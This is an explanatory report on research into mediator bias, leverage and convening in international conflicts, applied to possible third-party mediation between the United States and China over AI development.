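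In a 2008 study, Burcu Savun distinguished absolute from relative bias, according to Menninga (2024) in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*. Absolute bias is a leaning towards one party, whatever the mediator's relations with the other. Relative bias compares the two relationships. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, a trading power scores 8 for closeness to A and 7 for closeness to B, while a remote island scores 2 and 0. The trading power has more absolute bias towards A, but the island has more relative bias, because its scores differ by two points and the trading power's by only one. Savun argues that relative bias matters more to the outcome.

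Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, found that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones. He tested his theory on SHERFACS, a dataset that divides each dispute into phases. The phases show whether fighting broke out before or after a third party stepped in, which a single record for the whole dispute cannot. He also found that mediation that addressed what the parties did not know about each other was highly effective, and more effective than coercion.

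The weak point is that the theory and the data define bias differently. In Rauchhaus's model, bias depends on which settlement the mediator prefers. The SHERFACS coders scored bias on a five-point scale, looking first for visible aid to one party, then for public statements, and sometimes relying on past relations. A state that had armed one party for years but now wanted a compromise would count as biased in the data and could count as impartial in the model.

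In *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, Gent and Shannon (2011) studied claims over rivers, maritime zones and territory. Their findings offer a reason why neutral third parties might do better. Bias made a third party more likely to provide good offices and less likely to do something more involved, such as arbitrate. Settlement attempts by biased third parties also covered fewer issues.

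Neutral outsiders could have a better record than biased ones without being any better at the job, because the parties trust them with more. Suppose good offices settle 10 per cent of claims and arbitration settles 60 per cent, whoever is in charge. If biased outsiders provide good offices in nine cases out of ten and neutral ones in half, and both arbitrate the rest, the biased ones will settle 15 per cent of their claims and the neutral ones 35 per cent.

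*Should Peacemakers Take Sides* (Favretto, 2009) considers major powers that might impose a deal by force, and concludes that slightly biased powers do worse as mediators than either strongly biased or unbiased ones. When a power's interests closely match one party's, both parties are certain that it will enforce a settlement, so they reach one. When it favours one party only slightly, they doubt that it would fight, and talks tend to fail. An unbiased power looks for terms that both parties can accept, and does better than a slightly biased one.

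Favretto supports the model with American and British interventions in the Balkans, which are a narrow base of evidence. But if the pattern holds more widely, the results of any study that groups all biased mediators together will depend on how many of them were strongly committed.

### Civil wars

In a civil war, one party is a recognised government and the other usually wants to become one, or at least gain recognition. Svensson used data on internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003 and found that mediators who had supported the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements, but those who had supported the rebels had no effect on whether the parties signed.

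He explains the difference by what the government gives up when it signs. It recognises the rebels and gives them some power, and it fears they will use both against it. The rebels can calm that fear by accepting a mediator who is close to the government and will protect its interests.

Salamanca has another explanation, based on his finding that a mediator may protect a well-informed friend by withholding what the friend knows. Rebels know their own strength and resolve, while the government has to decide what reforms to offer them, so a mediator who favours the rebels will keep their secrets and achieve little. Both explanations predict Svensson's result, so it cannot show whether mediators who favour the government succeed by reassuring it or by informing it.

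Because a signed agreement may commit the parties to very little, *Who Brings Which Peace* (Svensson, 2009) examines the content of 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. Agreements were more likely to include power sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions on justice when the mediation was biased. Svensson argues that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and so has a reason to hurry, while a biased one cares what the agreement gives the side it favors.

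The contents of agreements also depended on whom the mediator favoured. Government-biased mediators more often produced amnesties for the government's side and territorial power sharing, while rebel-biased mediators more often produced political power sharing and outside security guarantees. An amnesty makes it easier for leaders to stop fighting, but Svensson warns that it can let human-rights abusers go free. He counts an agreement as "better" if it has provisions that earlier research had linked to lasting peace, so calling an agreement better is a prediction about its durability.

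The prospect of a substantial settlement could also lead the parties to choose a biased mediator. In *Luxory of Choice*, the final report on a project that ended in 2013, Svensson writes that governments and rebels have a reason to ask for a friendly mediator when they expect to make large concessions. Biased mediators would then get credit for settlements that were already likely.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, takes the opposite view of bias. His argument, discussed in the first section, is that the mediators most likely to make peace stay away, and it depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective. He offers qualitative evidence to show that this claim is plausible, so the evidence cannot outweigh Svensson's comparisons, but those comparisons do not rule out his claim either.

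### A friend of each side

Svensson counts a mediation as biased if any of the mediators had supported one side. Some of the successes he attributes to bias therefore came from coalitions of biased and neutral mediators, which he thinks may be especially effective. These coalitions could be common, because almost half of the civil-war mediation efforts from 1989 to 2005 involved more than one mediator.

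Menninga measured how well the sympathies within each mediation team balanced each other, and found that balanced teams were more likely to get an agreement. In Kydd's work on trust, a biased mediator can vouch for the other side only to the side it favors. A balanced team avoids this problem because a mediator close to the government can reassure the government, and one close to the rebels can reassure the rebels.

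The advantage held only for small teams. Balance also affected whether agreements stopped the violence, but in ways Menninga had not expected, so her results are stronger evidence that balanced teams help get agreements signed than that they help keep the peace. One of her examples is Angola, where the United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations on the Lusaka Protocol of 1994. During the Cold War, the United States had backed the rebels and the Soviet Union had backed the government. Large-scale fighting resumed in 1998.

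Several mediators can also undermine a peace process by sending the parties different signals, as happened in Burundi. *Complementary mediation* (Menninga, 2020) analysed 312 mediation efforts in civil wars from 1989 to 2006 and found that additional mediators reduced the chance of success, although coordination between them offset much of this effect.

Some international organisations have a similar balance among their own members. According to *Leanings and Dealings*, which covers civil wars from 1975 to 2004, organisations whose members had supported both sides did better as mediators than those whose members had stayed out. The organisations whose members stayed out may have cared less, since members with something at stake have more reason to put money and attention into the talks.

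Washington and Beijing formed a balanced team in 1998, when they took part in talks in Geneva with North and South Korea. Carnevale and Choi treat them as co-mediators, each closer to one of the Koreas. Stanley Roth, the chief American negotiator, said he could practically have written the Chinese delegation's talking points. Despite this agreement between the two powers, the talks ended in 1999 without a settlement between the Koreas.

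### Why the results conflict

| Study | Disputes | What counts as bias | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnevale and Arad (1996), in Carnevale and Choi | Students bargaining in a laboratory | Expected alignment; slant of the proposals | Fairness and acceptability, as judged by the students | Conduct mattered more than alignment |
| Gelpi (1999) | Conflicts between states | Alliance with one party | Success of the mediation | Allied mediators did better |
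| Rauchhaus (2006) | Disputes in the SHERFACS dataset | Aid, statements and past relations, on five points | Less fighting, peaceful settlement | Impartial mediators generally did better |
| Svensson (2007), in Svensson (2013) | Civil wars, 1989–2003 | Past support for one side | Negotiated settlement | Government-biased mediators did better; rebel-biased ones had no effect |
| Savun (2008), in Menninga (2024) | Conflicts between states | Closeness to one party, or to one more than the other | Success of the mediation | Relative bias matters more than absolute bias |
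| Svensson (2009) | 124 civil-war agreements, 1989–2004 | Past support for one side | Content of the agreement | Biased mediators got fuller agreements |
| Favretto (2009) | US and British interventions in the Balkans | Closeness of interests to one party's | Peaceful settlement | Strong bias or none did better than slight bias |
| Gent and Shannon (2011) | River, maritime and territorial claims | Bias of the third party | Resolving the claim | Unbiased third parties did better because they got the stronger tasks |
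| Beber (2012) | Violent conflicts, qualitative evidence | Bias of the third party | Resolving the dispute | Biased mediators were relatively ineffective |
| *Leanings and Dealings* | Civil wars mediated by international organisations, 1975–2004 | Members' support for the warring sides | Outcome of the mediation | Support for both sides did better than support for neither |
| Menninga (2024) | Civil wars, 1989–2005 | Balance of sympathies across the team | Agreement; end of violence | Small balanced teams got more agreements |

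A mediator's alliances, past support and present preferences often favor the same side, but Russia's role in Kosovo shows how they can differ. Russia had long backed Serbia, so it would count as biased under any measure based on relationships. Andrew Stigler objected to Kydd that by 1999 Russia no longer wanted what Milosevic wanted. A researcher who judged bias by Russia's history would count Chernomyrdin's mission as a success for biased mediation, while one who judged it by Russia's aims that summer might not.

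Whether a mediation counts as a success can also depend on which outcome is measured. The Lusaka Protocol was signed, but war resumed about four years later, so it succeeded only if the measure is a signed agreement. If biased mediators owe their reputation to signatures and provisions, a large study of how long peace lasted might not confirm it.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from mixing civil wars with disputes between states. In *Luxory of Choice*, Svensson reports that rebels have a reason to invite mediation because it brings them recognition, and that parties to civil wars accept it only in the most costly conflicts. Neither pattern holds between states. But the type of war cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Gelpi's evidence favoring biased mediators and Gent and Shannon's evidence against them both come from relations between states.

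Selection is also a problem, because records of mediations leave out the mediators whom a party rejected. In the model in *Biased Mediation*, the parties reject strongly biased mediators, and the rest are equally effective. In that case, a researcher who studied only the mediations that took place would conclude that bias was harmless, although it had kept some mediators from taking part.

Mediators with close ties to a disputant may also have good records partly because they are used when mediation is most likely to work. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, studied claims between states in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001. They found that ties between a third party and the disputants strongly influenced whether mediation took place, and they conclude that states have some foresight and turn to mediation when it is most likely to succeed.

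### The case for impartiality

The United Nations' 2012 guidance treats impartiality as essential, because a process that looks biased can stop progress. Mediators should treat everyone fairly and have no material interest in the outcome, and should hand over to someone else if they cannot. The guidance does not require complete neutrality, since UN mediators must uphold certain universal principles and may need to tell the parties so. Kosygin's even-handedness at Tashkent would meet the requirement of fair treatment, but the Soviet Union's interest in India would be harder to reconcile with the requirement to have no material interest in the outcome.

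This advice rests on practitioners' experience. The statistics above do not refute it, because they mostly describe mediators whom both parties had already accepted. Crescenzi and colleagues describe the dilemma that disputants say they prefer impartial mediators, while Kydd's theory implies that such mediators are harder to believe.

A mediator can lose one side's trust without backing the other. Norway tried to put the Tamil Tigers on a more equal footing with the Sri Lankan government by supporting the organisation's work on the peace process. Many in the Sinhalese majority then saw Norway as the rebels' friend. Svensson regards this as a common trap in unequal conflicts. Treating the two sides alike would have weakened the Tigers in the negotiations, which would also have been a way of taking sides.

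A party's acceptance of a mediator is poor evidence that it trusts the mediator. In Salamanca's model, a party with something to hide may accept a mediator who favours its opponent because refusing would reveal the secret. It refuses only when the conflict of interests is so large that mediation would hurt it whether or not it had anything to hide.

A neutral mediator can make it easier for a government to concede. In the mid-1950s the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, asked the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, to release American airmen captured during the Korean War, and China let them go. Carnevale and Choi argue that the same request would have been much harder to grant if it had come from President Eisenhower, because China would have been conceding to the United States. Hammarskjöld succeeded even though China had fought troops under the UN flag in Korea, so a mediator can still make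 concessions easier when their organisation has taken sides in the past.

Crescenzi and colleagues also show how a neutral mediator might become credible. They add to Kydd's model a penalty for sending a false report, equal to the chance of exposure multiplied by the size of the lie. In the numerical example in the last section, a neutral mediator cut her expected loss from conflict from 0.06 to 0.01 by exaggerating the danger. If the penalty when exposed is 0.5, she tells the truth whenever the chance of exposure is above one in ten, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 0.05 she would gain by lying. The chance of exposure has to be higher to keep her honest if the lie is small or if she would lose a great deal from a conflict.

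They expect democracies to run a greater risk of exposure, because journalists and legislators look into what envoys do. In 1852 the US Senate demanded the instructions of R. M. Walsh, an American envoy mediating between Haiti and St Domingo, and *The New York Times* printed them. The instructions told him to remain neutral and specified when to threaten Haiti with a naval blockade. In the data, mediation was more common and more successful when the third party was a democracy and when the disputants belonged to more of the same international organisations. Democracy is only a rough stand-in for the risk of exposure, though, because democracies differ from other states in many ways.

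Neutral mediators can also bring biased ones into the process. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States, Israel's main supporter, and the Palestine Liberation Organisation. Washington then moved from backing one side towards acting as a peacemaker. Svensson reports that many now see this as a more lasting achievement than Norway's secret talks between the Israelis and Palestinians, which produced the Oslo breakthrough and a Palestinian Authority but did not change the underlying conflict.

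### Which findings apply to AI

Because the United States and China are not at war, some of the findings above do not apply to them at all. Favretto's result depends on a power that might enforce a settlement militarily, and no third state could do that to either country. Svensson's explanation for the success of government-biased mediators depends on a government's fear of recognising rebels. Washington and Beijing are both recognised governments that could do each other serious harm, so neither is in the position of the rebels.

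Gent and Shannon's evidence is a better guide, since claims over rivers and maritime zones often involve states that are at peace and will keep dealing with each other. The comparison is still imperfect, because part of the neutral outsiders' advantage came from arbitration, and neither power is likely to let an outsider rule on its AI programme. But the evidence is still useful for showing which third parties do which kinds of work. A close American ally might be able to host a meeting or carry a message to Beijing, but China would probably want someone less committed to the American side for anything as ambitious as drafting limits on AI.

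Governments at peace can also refuse a mediator more easily than parties at war. Carnevale and Choi explain the acceptance of biased mediators partly by what Touval and Zartman call a hurting stalemate, in which continuing the conflict harms both parties and even an unwelcome mediator is better than none. Two governments that each expect to gain from faster AI development feel no comparable pressure to accept one. If either dislikes the proposed convener, it can carry on as before, so the UN's worry about losing one side matters more here than in most civil wars.

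Carnevale and Arad's experiment did not depend on a war, so its result about proposals should transfer fairly well to AI diplomacy. A state that China regards as America's friend could gain standing in Beijing by drafting a text that bound both powers equally. But the experiment did not involve secret information, so it gives no reason to think that fair conduct would make China more likely to believe that state's reports about American AI systems.

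Much of the information about AI belongs to companies, so findings such as Savun's, which rely on ties between governments, apply less well to AI. An ally's embassy in Washington may learn much about the government's intentions but not what a private laboratory's unreleased model can do. A friendly state is also less able to secure its ally's cooperation, because its influence over the ally's government may not extend to the firms that would have to keep the agreement.

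The closest match in the civil-war research may be what Svensson calls insiders, people from within the conflict such as religious figures and civic leaders. They know things that foreigners cannot easily learn, and bluffing is risky for them because they have to live with the parties afterwards. In his data, insiders increased the chance of a settlement even after he accounted for their tendency to take easier cases. Researchers and engineers who work with laboratories in both countries have some of the same advantages. But Svensson also expects insiders to lose access to one side as a conflict becomes polarised, so scientific contacts may be least informative when the rivalry is most intense.

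Observers can usually tell whether an army has resumed shelling, but a secret training run, or the copying of a model's weights to an undeclared data centre, could be much harder to detect. A security guarantee does little if the guarantor cannot see the breach, so the guarantees that Svensson found in agreements with biased mediators would mean less in an AI agreement. His explanation for fuller agreements may still apply. An American ally that feared a secret Chinese lead would have a reason to insist on inspections and precise definitions, while a convener that mainly wanted a signing ceremony could settle for a vaguer text.

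The same difficulty undermines the remedy Crescenzi and colleagues suggest for neutral mediators. The threat of exposure does little to keep a mediator honest if a false assurance about a hidden AI system would probably never be discovered. A neutral convener would be easier to believe if it had its own technical inspectors or if other governments could check its reports.

The balanced team holds up best across all three differences because it depends on each government having a friend present whom it already believes. Menninga tested it only in civil wars, and her clearest result is about whether the parties sign an agreement. A version for AI might pair one close American ally with one state that Beijing trusts. Membership in Pax Silica, the US-led AI supply-chain group, or the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would be an easy way to identify candidates.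 But like every measure based on alignment, it could mislead, since a state may join for the chips or the investment and care little about which power leads in AI.

Two such states would also have to work closely together while belonging to competing groups. Each would have to be willing to tell its own patron unwelcome things, such as that the other side really would accept a limit or would walk away from the current offer.

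## Leverage against facilitation

A mediator can tell a friendly government the truth and still fail to change its position. The mediator must then either keep talking or apply pressure by making the consequences of refusal worse. Pressure has a better record than talking of getting parties to sign, but the resulting agreements have often broken down sooner. Some lasted because the outsider that applied the pressure stayed for years.

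### What each style changes

Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute a stake worth 1. In a conflict, each would win half of it on average but lose 0.05 in the process, so conflict is worth 0.45 to either side. The bargaining range therefore runs from 0.45 to 0.55 for A, with B taking the rest.

They may miss that range if both are overconfident, like the players in the $100 game. A facilitator tries to correct their estimates by carrying messages or arranging meetings where each side can judge the other. However, Fey and Ramsay's theorem suggests that she needs information of her own. If she succeeds, A and B find a range that already existed.

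Even when both sides can see the range, they may not agree on a point in it. A wants 0.55, B wants A to have 0.45, and each may hold out, hoping the other gives way first. A formulator who proposes an even split lets each side accept without appearing to surrender to the other.

A formulator can also propose trades between issues. Suppose a dispute has two parts, worth 0.7 and 0.3 to side A, and 0.3 and 0.7 to side B. Splitting both parts equally gives each side 0.5, but giving each side the part it values more gives each 0.7. Algeria mediated such a trade between Iran and Iraq in 1975, when Iran gave up its support for Kurdish rebels in Iraq in exchange for the river boundary it wanted.

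If a manipulator can make either side 0.12 worse off for refusing, conflict is worth only 0.33 to each, and the range of acceptable splits widens to between 0.33 and 0.67. The range now includes splits that one side would have rejected without that pressure.

### The case for leverage

Zartman and Touval's *International Mediation* (1985) makes the classic argument that mediators need leverage. It draws on eight case studies, including the Tashkent talks, the Algerian mediation that freed American hostages in Iran, and the work of the Red Cross. It calls the three styles of mediation communicator, formulator and manipulator. The communicator may be little more than a "telephone wire" between the parties. The manipulator becomes a third player in the negotiation, and each party has to worry that the mediator will side with the other.

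"Leverage is the ticket to mediation," they write, because parties accept an outsider only if it seems likely to produce a deal or get them out of trouble. Each party welcomes the mediator's leverage over its opponent but objects to her leverage over itself. The mediator is often in a weak position because she has staked her reputation on a settlement and may fear failure more than the parties do.

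Zartman and Touval find only three sources of leverage:

- **The parties' need for a way out.** At Tashkent, Kosygin threatened to call off the mediation, which would have left India and Pakistan without one.
- **Shifting weight.** The mediator can lean towards one party or threaten to. The Soviet Union threatened to move away from India in the Security Council. During the Rhodesia talks, Britain threatened to back a settlement between the white government and African leaders that left out the guerrillas.
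- **Side payments.** Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, offered economic aid to white Rhodesians. The Organization of American States and the regional development bank told Latin American states in conflict that they would get no development money until they settled.

All three sources of leverage depend on what the parties want, and each has limits. A mediator who cuts off aid or contact also loses a way to communicate. The party under pressure may resent it, decide that it can do without the aid, or expel the mediator from the talks. A mediator also cannot safely promise one party more than she can get from the other. She has to deliver a promised reward if the offer works, but has to carry out a threat only if it fails.

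Zartman and Touval conclude that leverage comes above all from the parties' need for a solution, which a mediator can strengthen but not create. Their argument for leverage therefore depends less on threats and money than its best-known line suggests. In most of their cases, the mediator had to persuade the parties that continuing the conflict would be futile.

A mediator sometimes has to keep the conflict deadlocked. A party that is about to win doesn't need a mediator, so she may have to support the losing side temporarily. Zartman and Touval defend this partly by arguing that a defeated party may overturn the result later. But the mediator may also want to preserve her own role in the region, and in a war this support could prolong the fighting.

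Most of the eight cases ended in agreement, so they cannot show how often mediators with leverage fail. A later collection, introduced by Zartman (2008) in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, is more useful for this because it includes five cases that failed or had limited success. In Cyprus, the United Nations wanted Greek Cypriots to accept a plan for reuniting the island. The European Union could have made their membership depend on accepting it, but had already given up that leverage by promising them membership unconditionally. They rejected the plan.

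The same collection compares two mediators after the Falklands War. Switzerland was unbiased but made no progress. Argentina's new democratic government turned to the United States, which was known to favour Britain, because it could bring Britain to the negotiations. The American mediators relied mostly on persuasion, but eventually added recognition of the new democracy and renewed military supplies.

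### Mediators with a stake and mediators without one

Mediators also differ in whether they have interests of their own in the dispute. Princen (1992), in *Intermediaries in International Conflict*, calls those who do principal mediators and those who do not neutral mediators. A principal mediator can bargain with the parties directly, as President Carter did at Camp David, and can change the deal by adding rewards or penalties. A neutral mediator has nothing to trade, so it has to influence how the parties deal with each other, by pooling what they know or making a proposal that neither could make first.

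Princen's distinction differs from Kydd's distinction between biased and unbiased mediators. A power that wants stability in a region has interests there and can pay for a settlement, but it may not care which side gets more. In Princen's terms it is a principal, although Kydd would call it unbiased.

The Vatican is hard to classify as either a facilitator or a mediator with leverage. In 1978 Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over islands at the southern tip of South America. Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* describes how the Pope's envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, first got both governments to back away from war, after which the Vatican provided a forum for longer talks. The two countries signed a treaty in 1984. The Vatican had no aid or troops to offer, but it did have a form of leverage. Both countries had large Catholic populations, so either government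 would have lost support at home by rebuffing the Pope.

### What happens when pressure stops

In the earlier example, A and B each value conflict at 0.45. Suppose they are disputing a territory with a river through it, and the river is the only border either army could defend. That border gives A 0.65 and B 0.35, so B would rather fight than accept it. A mediator now threatens B with a penalty of 0.12 if it refuses.

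| | B's value from the deal | B's value from conflict | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 0.35 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| While the threat lasts | 0.35 | 0.33 | Sign |
| After the threat lapses | 0.35 | 0.45 | Return to conflict |

The penalty has to exceed 0.10, the gap between what B gets from the deal and what it expects from conflict. A reward would wear off too, as the aid did in the $100 game. A can see that B will want to return to conflict when the pressure ends, so A has reason to keep its army ready. B may take those preparations as a sign that A does not intend to keep the deal either.

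The agreement could outlast the threat if something else made conflict less attractive to B. Peacekeepers who reduced the value of a new attack to B by 0.12 would have the same effect as the penalty for as long as they stayed. B would also keep the deal if it came to expect only 0.38 of the stake from a conflict, because conflict would then be worth 0.33 to B, less than the river border. Facilitators and formulators have to find terms that the parties prefer without outside help, so their agreements do not have this weakness, but in this example they would not have reached an agreement.

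### The evidence on pressure

Beardsley and colleagues found that manipulation did the most to produce agreements and facilitation did the most to reduce tension in the long term, so they recommend that mediators use a balance of styles. Wilkenfeld and colleagues also found that manipulation was more likely than facilitation to produce good results in managing a crisis.

In his later book, *The mediation dilemma*, Beardsley tested his argument about fading influence on two datasets and several historical cases, including mediations by Kissinger and Carter. He concludes that the resulting peace is often fragile because the parties agreed to concessions they cannot sustain.

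Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found a similar result for ceasefires. "Unnatural" ceasefires, those brought about by third-party pressure, were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires also lasted longer when the battles had consistently favoured the same side. After such a war, both governments have similar expectations about what would happen if they fought again, so neither expects to get much better terms. If the battles have gone back and forth, each side may think it would win the next one. Werner and Yuen argue that getting the terms right may matter more than the rewards and penalties used to enforce an agreement.

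Because outsiders may push hardest for a ceasefire in the wars that are most likely to restart, *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) matched ceasefires reached under pressure with similar ones reached without it, in a sample from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down, and economic pressure made no difference in the long run. Military pressure was associated with longer peace.

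These results suggest that Werner and Yuen's finding does not apply to every kind of pressure. In the example above, B's behaviour depends on whether the consequences of returning to conflict stay severe. A diplomatic démarche takes little effort and is soon forgotten, while a government that has used force is perhaps easier to believe when it threatens to do so again. However, matching only accounts for differences that researchers have measured, and outsiders may use force only where they already intend to stay.

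In a study of civil wars, Lindsay Reid distinguished two kinds of leverage. Capability leverage comes from economic and military resources, while credibility leverage comes from a mediator's knowledge of the conflict and ties to the region. According to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*, capability leverage was most useful for getting an agreement signed, but agreements reached with credibility leverage lasted more than twice as long as those reached without it.

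### Dayton, Arusha and Aceh

By the summer of 1995, several mediators had failed to end the war in Bosnia, which began in 1992. That August NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb positions while Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking territory. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke negotiated while the bombing went on. In November he brought the presidents of Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia to an air force base in Dayton, Ohio, where they agreed to keep Bosnia as one state with two self-governing parts.

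Holbrooke had leverage of every kind that Zartman and Touval describe. The Serbs were losing ground and needed a settlement, the bombing had shifted the balance against them, and Milosevic wanted relief from the economic sanctions on Serbia. Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, considers Dayton a compelling case for heavy pressure because milder efforts had failed to stop the killing. He does not recommend such pressure as a way to build a self-sustaining peace, because Bosnia still faced a real risk of returning to ethnic conflict when he was writing.

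Military pressure continued after the Dayton agreement. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce it, and a smaller European Union force that took over in 2004 was still in Bosnia in 2025. Dayton is consistent with Pechenkina's finding about military pressure, but it also shows how long an outsider may have to stay.

In Rwanda, the government and the Tutsi-led rebels signed the Arusha Accords in 1993 under strong international pressure. The accords relied on a promised peacekeeping force, which arrived late and was weaker than expected. Extremist Hutu militias, whom the mediators had deliberately left out of the peace process, used the delay to establish themselves and then carried out the genocide of 1994. Beardsley argues that the earlier civil war had been much less dangerous to civilians, so the situation was not urgent enough to justify the pressure.

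Martti Ahtisaari, the former president of Finland, had no rewards or penalties to use when he mediated between Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement, a separatist group. Both sides made concessions, and the rebels became a legal political force. Conditions favoured Ahtisaari because the Indonesian army had made gains and the tsunami of December 2004 had created momentum for peace. Kofi Annan also lacked effective leverage when he tried to arrange a ceasefire in Syria, and he failed, since Russia and China were blocking Security Council resolutions that would have punished the government for continuing to fight.

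Beardsley concludes from cases like these that outsiders should use strong leverage only to stop ongoing or imminent mass killing, and should otherwise accept a slower process that produces a sturdier agreement. He recognises that leverage is also useful because it can make a promise of enforcement believable to a party that is afraid to disarm, and can protect leaders from a backlash at home by letting them blame the mediator for an unpopular concession. But it can trap a party in talks that its opponent is using to stall.

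### Why weaker mediators sometimes do better

*African Solutions to African Challenges* (Duursma, 2020) uses data on every mediation effort in Africa from 1960 to 2017. It finds that African mediators were far more likely than others to conclude negotiated settlements in the continent's civil wars, and that those settlements were more likely to last. If resources decided the outcome, African governments and organisations should have done worse than richer outsiders.

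He attributes African mediators' effectiveness to their legitimacy. African states widely believe that Africans should mediate African conflicts, so the parties find it harder to dismiss an African mediator, who can keep looking for acceptable terms and press the parties to comply. In support, he finds that African mediators were especially effective when the parties held that belief strongly.

A mediator's legitimacy could discourage refusal without the weakness of a payment. In the river example, suppose B's government would lose 0.12 in standing among its neighbours by walking out on a mediator they all respect. It would sign for the same reason as before, and it would lose the same standing if it broke the agreement five years later, so the mediator would not need to keep spending money or station troops.

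But African mediators may have had other advantages. A neighbouring government may know more about the parties than a distant one, and Reid's concept of credibility leverage combines that kind of knowledge with regional ties. Neighbours also have to live with the results, which gives them a reason to stay involved. Duursma's result depends on a belief shared by a particular group of states, so it does not show that a weak mediator would have the same authority elsewhere.

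### Who has leverage over both AI rivals

A third state has leverage over both the United States and China only if each wants something from it, it can grant or withhold that thing without the other's permission, and it can withstand the consequences.

The Netherlands comes closest to meeting the first condition. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. American AI companies depend on these machines because chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan use them to make those companies' processors. Chinese chipmakers also want the machines and buy ASML's older models.

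The Dutch position is much weaker on the second condition. As of the end of 2025, the Netherlands had never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, so it could not threaten to take them away. It could threaten to stop selling or servicing the older ones, or offer to sell the advanced ones in return for an agreement. But the advanced machines contain American parts, so the Dutch could make that offer only if Washington chose not to block the sale under its export rules. Pressing Washington would be harder still, because withholding machines would hurt Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers first, and the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

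South Korea is in a similar position with memory. In 2025 almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need came from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. South Korea could slow American AI companies by restricting exports, although Micron would gain some of the lost business. It could not freely offer the memory to China, because in December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to cover it, including some made abroad with American technology. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence, and both of its memory makers have factories in China.

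A large market gives a convener a different kind of leverage. American and Chinese AI companies both want European customers, and the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. That could push companies to publish safety information or test their models. But this leverage works on companies, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to bind governments, whose military AI does not depend on European sales. The EU also faces the problem that weakened it in Cyprus. Companies that already have access to the market will not make concessions to gain it, so the EU has to threaten to take it away, and a member state with its own interests may resist.

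Using any of this leverage would risk retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The United States can retaliate too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Both episodes suggest how the two powers might treat a mediator that applied pressure, though neither involved mediation.

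The likely retaliation also makes threats harder to believe. Suppose a supplier state would gain 0.20 from an agreement between the rivals and lose 0.08 by carrying out its threat. If a rival refuses to negotiate, carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of changing the rival's mind is above 40 per cent. If the supplier would gain only 0.05 from an agreement, carrying out the threat would never be worthwhile, and the rivals could dismiss it. If four suppliers shared the loss equally, each would lose 0.02, and the 40 per cent threshold would fall to 10 per cent.

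The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the EU might form such a group, but most of its members would be American allies, so Beijing would probably see the group's demands as American pressure. The group would also have to stay united for as long as the agreement needed support, and Beardsley warns that outside pressure fades faster when several heavy-handed third parties have to coordinate.

Pressure has another problem in a technological race. In Zartman and Touval's account, the mediator keeps the parties deadlocked so that neither thinks it can win. With AI, this might mean supplying chips or machines to whichever rival was behind. The leader would see that as hostile, and more people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon might still argue that AI meets Beardsley's test of imminent mass harm and that even a short-lived limit would buy time.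 That argument is strongest if both rivals can resume from roughly where they stopped. If one advanced in secret during the limit, the other could be worse off than if it had never signed.

Most states have nothing that both rivals need. They can host, carry messages and suggest terms, but Washington or Beijing may punish them for doing it badly, as Singapore's experience of pressure shows. Ahtisaari's success in Aceh is encouraging for such states, but both parties there already had strong reasons to settle. Neither the United States nor China appears to hold beliefs about who should mediate AI disputes that would give a small state the standing Duursma found among African mediators.

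States with some leverage may do better to seek modest commitments. In the river example, B needed a penalty above 0.10 because the deal was that much worse for it than conflict. If the deal had been only 0.01 worse, a small reward would have been enough. For a government, agreeing to attend a meeting or report a serious AI accident is a much smaller concession than capping its most capable systems. Supplier states could also contribute information. The Dutch and South Korean governments can learn much about how many machines and memory chips their companies have shipped, and to whom. They could use that information to check claims about computing power without threatening to cut anyone off.

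## How a convener runs a negotiation

A convener without leverage still controls the meeting. It decides who attends, what they discuss, whose draft they edit and when to stop. Bad decisions on these points can prevent a deal that most of the parties want, as Denmark found at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009.

### Why governments accept a chair

In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that governments hand procedure to a chair because talks among equals tend to break down without one. His cases come from the European Union, world trade talks and UN environmental conferences. Governments need a chair to manage the agenda, which otherwise grows too long or keeps changing. Each government also hides the least it would accept, so the chair has to find out in private whether a deal is possible. Tallberg calls this brokerage. Finally, the group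 needs the chair to represent it to outsiders.

These jobs give the chair confidential information that the parties do not share with each other, as well as control over the order of business. She can use both advantages to find a deal that suits everyone or to push the one she prefers.

Tallberg thinks a body's rules limit how far its chair can push. Suppose five governments are negotiating how strict a reporting rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the strictest rules they would accept are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If all five must agree, a chair who wants a strict rule can get no more than 2. If three votes are enough, she can get 5. How the chair is chosen matters too. When EU governments took turns as chair, each tolerated some favouritism because its own turn would come. UN conferences elect a chair and expect her to be neutral, so she soon loses authority if she serves her own government.

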